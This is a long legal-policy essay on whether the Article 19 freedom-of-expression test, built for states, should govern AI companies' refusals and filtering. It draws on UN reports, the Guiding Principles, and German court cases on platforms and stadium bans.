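# Applying state-addressed human rights tests to private AI companies

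## The test in Article 19 and the 2018 proposal to give it to companies

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that only states can join, is one of the main guarantees of freedom of expression in international law. A government that has joined may restrict what people say, publish or read only if the restriction meets conditions that lawyers usually shorten to legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. In 2018 David Kaye was the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018), he asked internet companies, mainly social networks, to judge their own content rules by the test that governments have to pass. Advocates now make the same demand of companies whose AI models refuse some requests, filter others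 and sometimes answer a milder question than the one the user asked.

### What a government may restrict

Article 19 is part of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in the same 1966 resolution as its sister treaty, the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. The article's first paragraph gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference, and no government may limit that right for any reason. The second paragraph protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", across borders and in any medium, so readers hold the right as well as writers. The third paragraph allows restrictions on expression only if they are "provided by law" and necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or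 public health or morals.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) is the fullest official interpretation of those lines. Member states elect the Committee's eighteen experts to oversee the Covenant, and a general comment is the Committee's published view of what an article requires.

Under the test, a rule counts as a law only if people can find it and understand it well enough to adjust what they do. It must also give the officials who enforce it enough guidance to tell forbidden expression from permitted expression, and may not simply leave the choice to them. Religious or customary law does not qualify. Kaye adds that a restriction a government adopts in secret does not qualify either.

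A government cannot add to the list of aims, even with a purpose that would justify limits on another Covenant right, and it cannot use a listed aim as cover for a different one. Some of the aims can be read broadly, and the Committee tries to restrict how governments interpret them. It objects when governments use secrecy or sedition laws to prosecute journalists and researchers over information that does not harm national security. Limits that protect morals must rest on principles that do not come "exclusively from a single tradition".

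The Committee treats necessity and proportionality together. A measure must be capable of protecting the interest, it must be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and its harm to expression must not outweigh what it protects. In one Canadian case, the Committee said that a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect the speakers of another, fails the test if the state could protect them without restricting anyone's expression. In another, it accepted the transfer of a teacher to a non-teaching job after he had published material hostile to a religious community, because the transfer protected children of that faith in the school district.

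The state must prove all of this. It has to produce the legal basis and show "in specific and individualized fashion" what the threat was and why this particular action was necessary and proportionate. That includes showing a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. The Committee also refuses governments a "margin of appreciation", the leeway some courts give a state to decide what local conditions require.

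### A law against insulting the president

The Committee has voiced concern about laws on lese majesty, disrespect for authority and defamation of the head of state, and it once considered such a law in an individual's complaint. In 1999 the Angolan journalist Rafael Marques de Morais blamed President dos Santos in newspaper articles for the destruction of the country and for promoting "incompetence, embezzlement and corruption". According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Rafael Marques de Morais v. Angola* (2005), armed police arrested him at home and the authorities held him for 40 days. A court sentenced him to six months in prison and a fine for "abuse of the press". Angola's Supreme Court quashed the defamation count, upheld the conviction for injury to the president, and suspended the prison term.

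Angola had a written statute, its Press Law of 1991, but a written statute alone does not satisfy the legality requirement. Marques argued that offences such as "abuse of the press" and "injury" were too vague for a journalist to foresee which political statements would be crimes. His bail terms were also unclear. They forbade certain unspecified activities that might lead to new violations, and he asked several times, without success, what that meant.

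The government's aims only partly fit Article 19(3). It permits restrictions that protect reputation, and the Committee accepts that public figures may benefit from the Covenant like anyone else. But the Supreme Court had also relied on the respect due to "the organs of sovereignty" and the symbols of the state, which Article 19(3) does not mention. Marques drew the line between personal and political criticism, so a law may protect a president's personal reputation but may not shield the office-holder from political attack.

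Even if the aim was to protect the president's personal reputation, the state would have to explain why milder means would not be enough. A president can answer critics in public, with far better access to an audience than most of them have, or sue for damages in a civil court. The trial court also refused to hear evidence on whether the articles were true, because the Press Law did not allow such evidence against the president.

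The Committee found against Angola because the sanctions were too severe to be a proportionate way of protecting public order or the honour of a public figure who "as such, is subject to criticism and opposition". It said that excluding the truth defence made matters worse. Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, quotes this reasoning in a press release. Six years later, the Committee cited the case in its general comment to support the rule that even heads of state are legitimately open to criticism. In the same comment, it said that prison is never an appropriate penalty for defamation.

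The Committee asked Angola for information four times between 2002 and 2004, received none, and gave due weight to Marques's allegations so far as he had substantiated them. Because the state must justify a restriction, a state that doesn't respond is likely to lose. A better-drafted law might have passed the test, though. A civil remedy for deliberate falsehoods about a politician's private life, with truth as a defence and modest damages, would have a fair chance of meeting every condition.

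### What the test assumes about the restrictor

Marques's complaint fits the test so neatly because the party that silenced him was a state.

A state has a legislature, and "provided by law" presupposes such a body, with authority to make rules for everyone in the territory, publicly and by a regular procedure. A state also has coercive power. When the Committee rules out corporal punishment and warns against excessive penalties for defamation, it has in mind an authority that can impose such punishments on a person who cannot simply leave, as a customer could.

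Every purpose listed in Article 19(3) is to protect either another person's rights or a public interest that a government looks after. The list does not include profit or the popularity of whoever imposes the restriction.

Finally, Article 2 of the Covenant obliges each state to provide an effective remedy when someone's rights have been violated, and Article 14 entitles people to a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. Kaye treats oversight by independent judges as part of legality. The drafters did not assume that national courts would always behave well. In Angola, for example, the trial judge barred Marques's lawyer from practice for six months. Marques could still take his case to the Committee because Angola had accepted its complaints procedure.

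A company has at most rough counterparts to these. It writes rules without having been elected, and it can close accounts but cannot imprison anyone. It has to satisfy its owners, and any appeals desk it runs is part of the company.

### "Human rights by default"

Kaye proposed applying the test to companies despite that gap. His report appeared in the spring of 2018 and was the first UN report on the regulation of what users post online, according to Douek (2018) in *U.N. Special Rapporteur's Latest Report on Online Content Regulation*. Most platforms at the time removed posts under "community standards" they had written themselves. Kaye wanted them to write the relevant principles of human rights law directly into those standards and their terms of service, so that decisions about content would follow "the same standards of legality, necessity and legitimacy that bind State regulation of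 expression". He called this "human rights by default".

He favors international human rights law partly because he thinks the alternatives are bad. Private norms vary with each company's business model and with vague claims about what the community needs, which produces a "platform law" that users can neither predict nor challenge. National law doesn't suit a company that wants one set of rules for users in a hundred countries. International human rights law already applies across borders.

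He also expected the standard to strengthen companies' position with governments. A platform that consistently applies Article 19 can hold a ministry to it when the ministry requests a removal, whereas a platform that removes posts at its own discretion has little basis to refuse. Douek cites examples of the pressure Kaye had in mind. Pakistan had obtained a local version of YouTube without content that its government found offensive, and Facebook had an agreement with Israel to remove what the government flagged as incitement. She adds that companies can also neglect countries too small or too poor to matter commercially, as when Facebook put few resources into moderation in Myanmar while hate speech there fuelled ethnic violence.

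Kaye rejected the concern that a free-speech standard would restrict companies too much, arguing that human rights law has never protected expression without limit. He said companies could still act against incitement, or against harassment meant to silence women and sexual minorities, and would have a common vocabulary for explaining their actions.

Douek questions how common that vocabulary is, citing a survey by the lawyers Amal Clooney and Philippa Webb, who found that the sources of international law on speech conflict and that tribunals have read them inconsistently. The United States, home of the largest platforms, has entered reservations to the Covenant so that it is not bound by anything more restrictive of speech than its own First Amendment. These disagreements seriously weaken the promise of predictability, since users want to know the details and tribunals differ on them. They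 weaken the argument about governments less, because a company resisting a censorship order needs only a standard that the government has ratified.

Kaye also changed the test when he applied it to companies. He allowed them to consider the size, structure and function of their platforms when they assess necessity and proportionality. His advice to them puts "legality" in quotation marks and has no separate paragraph on legitimate aim. He told states not to delegate to companies the decision about which speech is lawful, so his proposal concerns how companies should use a power they already have.

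Kaye described the framework as applicable to all relevant actors in information and communications technology, well beyond social media. He wanted every segment of the sector that moderates content or acts as a gatekeeper to help build industry-wide accountability bodies. That August, a companion report, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Kaye, 2018), asked companies to orient the rules and the design of their AI systems around universal human rights principles. The report was most concerned with AI that ranked search results, arranged news feeds and flagged posts for removal. Applying the framework to a model that composes text goes a step beyond those uses.

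### Where an AI company restricts output

A social network usually acts on a post that somebody has already written. An AI company can act much earlier, and in more places. For example, if a user asks a chatbot for a satirical poem about a president, the company can act before the poem is written.

The first place is the training data, the enormous collection of text that a model learns from. The company chooses and cleans this text. If it includes little satire in the user's language, the poem will be weak, even though nobody has refused the request. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which deals with the equivalent article on free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights, notes that English is still overrepresented in such data and that speakers of other languages get worse information as a result.

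Next comes post-training, a further round of training that turns the raw model into an assistant. The company reinforces the kinds of answer it wants, sometimes guided by a written behaviour document. Most of a model's habits of refusal come from this stage. It may learn to decline to mock real people, or to offer a gentle poem about politics in general instead. Either way, the restriction is spread across the model's numerical weights, so no one can identify a specific line that stopped this poem.

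System instructions are easier to find, at least for the people who wrote them. The company, or a business customer building a product on the model, places this text before every conversation, normally where the user can't see it. An instruction to avoid party politics would be enough to stop the model from writing the poem. Whoever writes the instruction can add or delete it in a minute, without retraining the model.

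Separate filters are programs that screen a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. A filter that scores the poem as harassment can block it after the model has written it. The Council of Europe considers that such filtering can amount to content moderation and, in the worst case, become censorship if its design is disproportionate. It expects the most trouble when automated screening has no human oversight and misses context, for example in parody and satire.

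The company's usage policy is its published set of rules on what customers may do with its models. The company can build these rules into technical measures such as training and filters, and it can also enforce them against the customer with a warning, a suspension or a permanent ban. Kaye found that social networks used much the same escalating penalties. A ban is the bluntest measure because it stops every later request from that account, including requests that the rules allow.

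A user who gets no poem, or a weak one, usually cannot tell which of these was responsible. That is a problem for a test whose first step is to identify the rule and who applied it.

### From the state to the company

Companies can block speech just as states can, but the Covenant binds only states. Lawyers use the term "horizontal application" for applying a right that protects people against the state to relations between private parties. The UN Human Rights Committee has taken a step toward this by holding that states must protect people from private acts that would impair their freedom of expression, so far as the rights in question are "amenable to application between private persons or entities". This duty still falls on the state, and the qualification leaves its extent unclear. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address companies directly, but they are not binding.

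The poet might have a claim against the company, or might only be able to ask a government to make the company behave differently. There might also be no claim at all, because a private firm is free to decide what its product will write.

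## Whether human rights duties can reach a company at all

The poet cannot take the company to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints only against states. In its General Comment 31 of 2004, the Committee wrote that the Covenant's obligations have no direct effect between private parties in international law. Some older language suggests that private parties do have duties. The Covenant's preamble mentions duties that individuals owe one another, and the preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 calls on "every organ of society" to promote respect for rights, which would include a company. But neither preamble provides a procedure for complaints against companies.

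Governments have been negotiating a treaty on business and human rights since 2014. The drafts have mostly set out what states should require of companies, so even a finished treaty would probably give the poet a claim against a government rather than the company. For now, the poet can ask a government to step in, appeal to a non-binding standard, or hold the company to its own promises.

### Asking a government to step in

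The state's duty to protect people from private interference is partly enforceable. Under General Comment 31, a state can itself violate the Covenant if it tolerates such interference or makes no serious effort to prevent, investigate and redress it. Someone silenced by a company can go to a national court if national law allows it, and then to the Committee if the state has accepted the complaints procedure.

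The Committee limits this duty to rights that can apply between private parties. Freedom from slavery clearly qualifies, since private employers have enslaved people, while the right to a fair criminal trial clearly doesn't, since only a state holds criminal trials. Freedom of expression is less clear. A gang that beats up a journalist has impaired it, but an editor who turns down an article has not, since otherwise every rejected article would be a human rights matter. The Committee did not explain in either comment where a company's content rules would fall.

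Another difficulty is that the state a user can complain about may have little power over the company. An Angolan user could in principle complain to the Committee, as Marques did, and argue that Angola had failed to protect him from a Californian company's filter, but Angola has little power over that company. The United States has much more, but it joined the Covenant without accepting individual complaints. Most of the leading models come from the United States and China, and China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it.

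Governments have not shown much interest in the task either. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at India's AI summit in 2026. According to *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (Anzabi, 2026), the declaration called for voluntary, industry-led measures and referred to "social good" without attaching any rights standards to it.

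A government that does act may leave the poet worse off, because the same duty to protect people from private harm is a reason to make companies filter more, for instance against harassment or fraud. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, raised this danger in November 2026. *GNI Submission on the Strategic Priorities of the UN Special Rapporteur* (Anjum, 2026) summarises its warning that vague prohibitions and broad removal powers encourage censorship and self-censorship. When a ministry orders a block, though, the restriction is the state's own, so the Article 19 test applies in full even if a company runs the filter.

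### What the Guiding Principles expect

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed in 2011, distinguish the state's duty to protect human rights from the company's responsibility to respect them. Di Stefano (2025), in *International human rights law in content moderation*, follows John Ruggie, the political scientist who drafted the Principles, in tracing the state's duty to international legal obligations and the company's responsibility to a social norm. That responsibility covers anyone whose rights the company affects, customer or not, and applies even where the local government neglects its own duties.

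Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address harm they are involved in. Principle 12 sets the minimum list of rights, which includes everything in the Covenant. A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and should try to prevent harm that its business partners cause in connection with its products (13). This applies to companies of every size, although small ones may use simpler methods (14). A company should adopt a public commitment, approved at its most senior level, and back it with suitable procedures (15 and 16). It should also carry out human rights due diligence, which means assessing its actual and likely effects, consulting the people concerned, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked, and reporting on it (17 to 21). If it has caused harm, it should help to remedy it (22). Where national law conflicts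 with human rights, it should look for ways to honour the rights anyway (23). If it cannot do everything at once, it should start with the gravest harms and those that delay would make irreversible (24).

For the poet, this would mean that the company had asked before launch whether the model's refusals would burden political satire. It would also have opened a channel for complaints and perhaps consulted satirists.

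But the poet could not make them do so, because the Principles have no enforcement body. In countries that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which adopt the same approach, a user can complain to a government office that offers mediation but cannot impose an outcome. Some national and European laws have made parts of due diligence compulsory. Otherwise, the pressure comes from investors, customers and the press. A 2025 United Nations report on AI procurement and deployment found that existing routes to a remedy were struggling to keep up with the rapid and mainly unregulated spread of AI systems.

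### What companies have promised

A company can also bind itself, at least morally, by making a public commitment. Meta set up a human rights team in 2019 and committed itself to the Guiding Principles in its 2021 corporate human rights policy. Di Stefano points out that the policy also lists treaties that Meta relies on "depending on the circumstances", without specifying the circumstances.

In January 2025 Meta loosened its protections against hate speech and announced the end of its US fact-checking programme. IPS Noticias' *El poder de los oligarcas tecnológicos supera al de los Estados* (2026) reports that Irene Khan, who succeeded Kaye as Special Rapporteur, criticised Meta for doing this without public consultation or a human rights impact assessment. Such an assessment is the first step in due diligence. Meta's earlier promise did at least give Khan a standard that the company had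 accepted.

Among the developers of leading AI models, companies with older internet businesses have made the clearest commitments. Google and Microsoft helped found GNI in 2008, and Facebook, now Meta, joined in 2013. Google and Microsoft have also endorsed the Guiding Principles in their own human rights statements.

Anthropic and OpenAI have used the language of human rights in documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration for the first "constitution" of its model Claude in 2023, and OpenAI described human rights as paramount to its mission in its 2025 Model Spec. These passages guide the model's conduct, while a policy commitment under principle 16 also covers the company's conduct, including its decisions about what the model will refuse.

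The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on social and environmental performance, assessed 200 technology companies and found that 77 had published AI principles, and 41 of those included respect for human rights. The sample includes chipmakers and consumer apps as well as model developers, so the results reflect the technology sector more than model developers in particular.

A company's membership in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) would give the poet limited help. Di Stefano notes that GNI concentrates on what companies do when governments press them to remove content or hand over data. In its November 2026 submission to Khan's successor, Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez, GNI again put the expansion of government powers first. AppLogic Networks joined that month after a year as an observer. It sells network-management technology, and for such a firm government demands are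 the main concern. GNI's principles would apply to a member that blocked the poem on a ministry's orders, but they were not written to cover a company's own refusals.

### The "legal impossibility" argument

Some lawyers argue that a private company cannot have human rights responsibilities under international law, because only states negotiate and join treaties, and a treaty cannot bind an outsider. The international lawyer Andrew Clapham calls this the "legal impossibility" argument and rejects it. If the argument is right, a company that announces its compliance with Article 19 is claiming to follow a rule that does not apply to it.

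Di Stefano accepts that human rights treaties do not directly bind companies, but disputes the inference that companies therefore cannot have human rights duties. She compares it to an error about international crimes. In *Kiobel* (2010), the majority of a US appeals court reasoned that corporations could not be liable under international law because international tribunals had only had power to try individuals. Di Stefano argues that a tribunal's founding document determines whom it may try, but not who can break the underlying rule. Several countries have copied the crimes in the International Criminal Court's treaty into their own law and prosecute companies for them.

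She also cites the Rwanda tribunal, which convicted business leaders who had used their companies' resources to take part in genocide. That example is weaker, because the tribunal convicted individuals, not companies, and nobody doubted that individuals could be liable.

Clapham also suggests that a case "can be made" that human rights are rules everybody has to respect, and that treaties spell out the exceptional extra duties of states. Together, the two replies show that nothing in international law stops a company from using Article 19 as its standard, or the UN from urging it to. This is enough for Kaye's proposal, but not for a poet who wants to sue.

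Brenda Dvoskin, a legal scholar whom Di Stefano answers at length, accepts that the Guiding Principles apply to social media companies but questions which right those companies should respect. In her view, international law recognises a freedom of expression that companies should not infringe, but it has never recognised a right to speak on a privately owned service. Kaye's followers are therefore asking companies to guarantee a new right that international law does not oblige even states to protect. On this reading, the company would wrong the poet by giving his name to a ministry that wanted to arrest him, but not by declining the poem for reasons of its own.

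Di Stefano relies on the UN's interpretive guide to the Principles, under which a company has an adverse impact whenever its action "removes or reduces the ability" of a person to enjoy human rights. Content rules can have this effect. She adds that companies cannot address only the few kinds of speech that international law forbids outright, such as incitement to genocide. For example, international law protects much false speech, but disinformation can damage other people's rights in an election or an epidemic.

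The definition does not fully answer Dvoskin's point, because applying it requires knowing what the right includes. If freedom of expression were only a freedom from the state, no private refusal could reduce anyone's enjoyment of it. The general comments are better evidence against her. In them, the Committee assumed that private acts can impair freedom of expression, then limited the duty to suitable cases. This rules out the narrowest version of her view but leaves much room for disagreement about the rest.

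Di Stefano (2024) admits in *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation* that nobody has yet properly worked out how a company's duties differ from a state's. She partly blames how little companies disclose about their moderation. She also expects the law to keep changing, as it did when the Committee first considered whether a state could deport someone into conditions that climate change had made deadly. Dvoskin would presumably reply that a treaty body with a mandate from states made that change, and that a company has no such mandate.

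### Who can owe a human right

Philosophers have argued directly about why companies should have any human rights duties, a question lawyers can leave open. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what human rights are for.

Charles Beitz, in *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009), describes human rights as an international practice that developed after the Second World War to protect urgent human interests against predictable dangers. States have the primary responsibility, and other states and international bodies have reason to act when a state fails. On his account, a company is mainly one of the dangers that the state has to control.

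The business ethicist Nien-hê Hsieh argued in 2015 that companies should not be given human rights obligations. In his account, human rights express people's equal moral standing, and public institutions are responsible for securing that standing. He also argued that most of what campaigners want from companies already follows from ordinary morality, above all from the duty not to harm people, such as by poisoning factory workers.

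Florian Wettstein and David Bilchitz both think companies can owe human rights duties. In *Multinational Corporations and Global Justice* (2009), Wettstein argues from the power of the largest multinationals, which he regards as quasi-governmental institutions with obligations that go beyond avoiding harm. In *Fundamental Rights and the Legal Obligations of Business* (2021), Bilchitz argues that rights protect people's basic interests, which a company can damage as badly as a government can. How much a particular company owes depends on factors including the person's vulnerability, the company's capacity to act, its function in society, and how much freedom it should have to pursue its own aims. He uses proportionality to weigh these factors, which brings him closer than the others to a version of the Article 19 test for companies. Unlike a government, however, a company has a freedom of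 its own that must be weighed.

Hsieh's suggestion that ordinary duties are enough is least convincing for freedom of expression. A poisoned worker has been harmed in the everyday sense, but a poet who asked for a satire and was refused has only gone without a service, which everyday morality rarely counts as harm. Hsieh could accept this and say that the poet has no serious complaint. His opponents would say that ordinary duties leave something out, because a thousand such refusals could reduce a country's political humour without harming any one person very much.

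Beitz's view has a different weakness, because it rests on practice and practices change. Governments endorsed the Guiding Principles, so on his own terms companies now have a recognised place in the practice. Di Stefano's argument about legal change fits this point. But those governments gave companies a "responsibility" and kept the word "duty" for states, and a defender of Beitz can fairly cite that choice.

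### Does an AI company govern?

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, talks about AI companies much as Wettstein does about multinationals. In September 2026, he warned the Human Rights Council that a few men with almost unlimited power control AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He meant the people in charge of Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the four companies listed in *UN rights chief names 4 AI giants* (The News International, 2026). In November, he compared global AI governance to the Middle Ages, with power held by a few "tech barons" (Kitson, *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*, 2026).

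According to IPS Noticias, Khan's final report, *Freedom of expression in new frontiers*, adds that OpenAI's revenue exceeds the gross domestic product (GDP) of 80 countries and that almost a billion people use ChatGPT every week. The revenue comparison proves little, because revenue counts all of a company's sales while GDP counts the value a country adds, and the government of even a very poor country can tax and imprison people. The number of users matters more, because all of them work under rules that one company chose and can change overnight.

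In some ways a company enforces its rules more thoroughly than a state could, because a filter can check every request before the answer appears, while police catch only some offenders after the fact. But users can leave a company more easily than people can leave a state. Our poet can open a rival's chatbot in another tab. He can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numerical weights, and run it on his own machine, where the developer can neither see the poem nor block it. With some skill, he can retrain the model to stop refusing. An AI company therefore has much less power over such a user than a social network does, because the social network controls access to an audience that a rival can't supply.

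Most people cannot easily switch to another AI model. Employees may have to use the assistant that comes with their office software, and pupils may have to use the one their school bought. A capable open model needs expensive hardware, and speakers of a small language may find only one model that writes it well. Competition also helps little if the competitors all refuse the same things, as they may when they face the same lawsuits and press coverage. Even open-weight models come with refusals trained in by their developers, which most users will never remove.

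So an AI company governs some people in some respects, and how far it does so changes with the market. If the whole duty rested on power, the poet's claim against a company would shrink whenever a new competitor launched. By contrast, a government that banned Marques from one newspaper could not have escaped the test by pointing to the others, although the Committee might have counted those alternatives when it weighed proportionality. Bilchitz's account handles this better, because in it power affects how much a company owes but does not by itself decide whether it owes anything.

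If companies' power is the problem, an alternative to regulating how they use it is to reduce it. At the press conference recorded in OHCHR's *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, Khan said that breaking the digital monopolies must become a priority, because governments find it almost impossible to regulate companies of that size. Breaking them up would help the pupil and the employee more than it would help a poet whom ten competing companies all turn away.

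### A duty to check and a duty to justify

Even if companies have a responsibility to respect freedom of expression, they do not necessarily have to pass the Article 19 test. Nothing in principles 11 to 24 of the Guiding Principles makes legality, a legitimate aim or necessity a condition for restricting what people say. Kaye supplied the connection. Principle 12 refers companies to the rights in the Covenant, Article 19 is one of them, and its third paragraph is the obvious place to look for which restrictions respect the right. He later put this modestly, writing in a 2019 report that Di Stefano quotes that companies lack the obligations of governments but have the kind of impact that requires them to "assess the same kind of questions" about their users' expression.

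This inference is reasonable, but others are possible. Due diligence is a way to find and reduce harm, and a company may rank the harms and start with the worst. The Article 19 test requires whoever imposes a restriction to justify it.

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks a few dozen satirical poems a day. A company doing honest due diligence might record the problem, judge it minor compared with the fraud its model makes easier, and schedule a repair for next year. Principle 24 allows the company to prioritize in this way. But each block fails the Article 19 test immediately, because no legitimate aim required it. Due diligence also covers harm caused by a model's answers, so a conscientious company might end up refusing more requests than before.

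UN experts have kept states' human rights duties separate from companies' responsibilities. The clearest example is the *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, which Irene Khan, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, adopted on 24 October 2025 with her counterparts at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The declaration lists the test among its recommendations to states. When a state responds to the risks of AI, any restriction on seeking, receiving or imparting information must be prescribed by law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate, and it must not suppress political commentary or satire that international law permits.

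The list for companies is longer and has no such clause. The experts say companies should comply with the Guiding Principles and carry out due diligence at every stage of an AI system's life, with specific attention to freedom of expression. Companies should publish the assessment and open it to independent scrutiny. They should also train staff in human rights standards, explain how their systems work, let users appeal decisions about content, and provide remedies. The experts say states should make due diligence compulsory.

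The experts wrote out the three conditions for states but chose other words for companies, which weighs against reading the test into the part on companies. The text does offer some support for that reading. The experts addressed their general principles to both states and "other stakeholders", including the principle that any restriction must respect international human rights standards. They also ask companies to make certain policies, including those that protect the rights of others, easy to find and understand, and to apply them consistently, which closely resembles the legality condition. Finally, they preserve users' freedom to ask a court whether a company's measures are compatible with freedom of expression, and the court would need some standard to decide that.

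The Human Rights Council took a similar approach in July 2026. Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* reports that a unanimous resolution called on governments to ensure that measures protecting reputation, national security, public order and public health comply with the principles of lawfulness, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality.

Khan's final report (A/HRC/62/67), dated 11 June 2026, gives most of the work to states. She wants them to form coalitions with civil society and independent experts, set up regulators free of political influence, and root regulation in human rights law. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of 'Crisis of Expression'* lists further measures, including stronger data protection, compulsory due diligence for technology companies, and rules that let users move their data to a competing service. CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur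 addresses state and corporate power* also records the requirement that restrictions on expression be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Speaking to journalists in Geneva, Khan called on companies to design products with human rights in mind from the start and to do their due diligence, particularly where children are concerned.

At the same press conference, Khan said that the imbalance of power between states and technology companies challenges a model in which states are primarily obliged to protect people's rights. In the report, however, she finds no gaps in international human rights law and blames a lack of political will. If she is right, the poet's best hope is a government that makes the company examine its refusals, and the company can still choose whether to meet Kaye's stricter demand.

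## What courts and legislation require of private firms

Under Khan's proposals, the poet must wait for a government to act. In Germany he could also sue in a civil court, because German judges take constitutional rights into account when they decide disputes between private parties.

A person in Germany could not sue a private company for breaching the constitution, because the Basic Law binds the legislature, the executive and the courts. They would have to rely on contract or property law instead. German private law contains many broad phrases such as "good faith", and judges must consider fundamental rights when they decide what these phrases mean in a particular case. Lawyers call this indirect horizontal effect. Because a court is part of the state, a judge who ignores those rights violates them, and the losing party can complain to the Federal Constitutional Court.

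*Deplatforming auf Grund von Nutzungsregeln der Anbieter von Social Media-Plattformen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2022), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, traces the method to the Lüth judgment of 1958. Erich Lüth, who ran Hamburg's press office, had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, the director of the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The production company sued, and a Hamburg court held the boycott call unlawful under the Civil Code. The Constitutional Court overturned that judgment because the Hamburg judges had disregarded Lüth's freedom of expression.

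### The stadium ban

In 2006 a sixteen-year-old Bayern Munich fan went to a match at MSV Duisburg's stadium. Rival fans fought afterwards, and police detained about 50 people, including him, to identify them. Prosecutors opened a rioting investigation. The local police chief suggested a ban, and MSV Duisburg banned him from every stadium in Germany until June 2008, using a power the clubs had given one another. The prosecutors later dropped the case because any guilt was minor. The club kept the ban anyway, without hearing him, and Bayern expelled him and cancelled his annual pass.

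The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Decision in “Stadium Ban” proceedings clarifies the indirect horizontal effects* (2018) summarises how the judges dealt with a fan's complaint about a stadium ban. They weighed the club's property right, which includes the right to decide who comes in, against the fan's right to equal treatment. They began from the club's freedom, since people may normally choose whom they deal with and need not treat everyone alike.

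The case was different because the clubs had chosen to open their matches to a large audience without picking individuals, and because a nationwide ban considerably affected the fan's part in social life. An organiser in that position may not exclude a particular person without a factual reason. The judges compared the organiser's power to the power that comes from a monopoly or a structural advantage.

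The judges required the club to make reasonable efforts to establish the facts, to hear the fan, normally before banning him, and to give him reasons on request so that he could go to court. The club did not have to prove that he had committed a crime, only specific facts that supported a concern about future trouble. He had knowingly kept company with a violent group, so he lost. The judges also accepted that the civil proceedings had given him a late chance to be heard, and that the football association had since changed its guidelines.

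Under Article 19, a state must show a direct connection between the expression and the threat, whereas the club needed only a well-founded concern about what a teenager might do. The Constitutional Court also left the civil courts wide discretion, saying it would intervene only if they fundamentally misunderstood the right involved. Because the case was about equal treatment, it did not settle how the same reasoning would apply to speech.

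### A party's page before an election

A year later the Constitutional Court received a case about Facebook. In January 2019 the Third Way, a right-wing party, shared an article on the site that contrasted poor Germans in a district of Zwickau with asylum seekers who, it said, sometimes showed their gratitude through violence and crime. Facebook classed the article as hate speech, made it less visible and stopped the party from posting for 30 days. The party objected, citing its freedom of expression. Facebook then disabled the party's profile, and the ordinary courts refused to intervene.

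On 22 May, shortly before the European elections, the Federal Constitutional Court (2019) ordered Facebook to restore a party's access to its page until voting was over, without deciding who was right. In urgent cases the court compares the harm of wrongly refusing an order with the harm of wrongly granting it, and here wrongly refusing was clearly worse. If the court refused and the party later won the case, the party would have gone through the election without a page that could reach some of the 30 million people who, according to Facebook's advertising, used its services in Germany each month. If the court granted the order and Facebook later won, the company would have hosted an unwanted page for a few days.

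The party had an interest in being able to campaign and the company in choosing whom it hosts, but the court weighed only the consequences of a temporary order. It expressly left open whether a social network owes its users equal treatment, and it required Facebook only to restore access. The decision is useful as a precedent mainly because it shows that the judges thought the question serious enough to need a full hearing.

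### The Facebook judgments

On 29 July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided two claims by Facebook users. UK Human Rights Blog's *Germany’s federal court declares Facebook’s hate speech curbs to be in breach* (2021) gives the facts from the court's press release. One user had written that murders by Islamic immigrants had no consequences, while the authorities treated Germans as criminals for their view of their homeland. The other had commented on a video of a person from a migrant family who refused to be checked by a policewoman, writing that such people would never integrate and could only murder, steal and riot. In August 2018 Facebook deleted both posts as hate speech and temporarily blocked the users from posting, commenting and using its Messenger service.

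German appeal courts had disagreed about such cases. The Berlin court had remarked in 2019 that YouTube must not remove a permissible opinion. The Nuremberg court, in one of the two cases now before the Federal Court of Justice, held that a network could require moderate language to keep coarse posts from driving other users away.

The Federal Court of Justice started with contract law. Both users had clicked "I agree" on Facebook's new terms in 2018, so the terms were part of their contracts. But under section 307 of the Civil Code, a standard term is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party contrary to good faith. The judges had to interpret that test in light of both sides' fundamental rights.

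The Federal Court of Justice first asked whether those rights bound Facebook as tightly as they bind the state. In 2015, the Constitutional Court had let protesters hold a rally on a privately owned square open to the public, saying that a private party's duties can come close to the state's or even equal them. The Federal Court of Justice thought such strict duties could apply to a company that provides the basic framework of public communication, as the postal service once did. Facebook did not qualify because it offers an important place to communicate online but does not provide internet access.

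The judges found that Facebook dominated the market, that users could not easily switch to another network, and that access to Facebook largely determined whether some people could take part in social life. These findings counted in the users' favour, as did freedom of expression, which protected posts like theirs.

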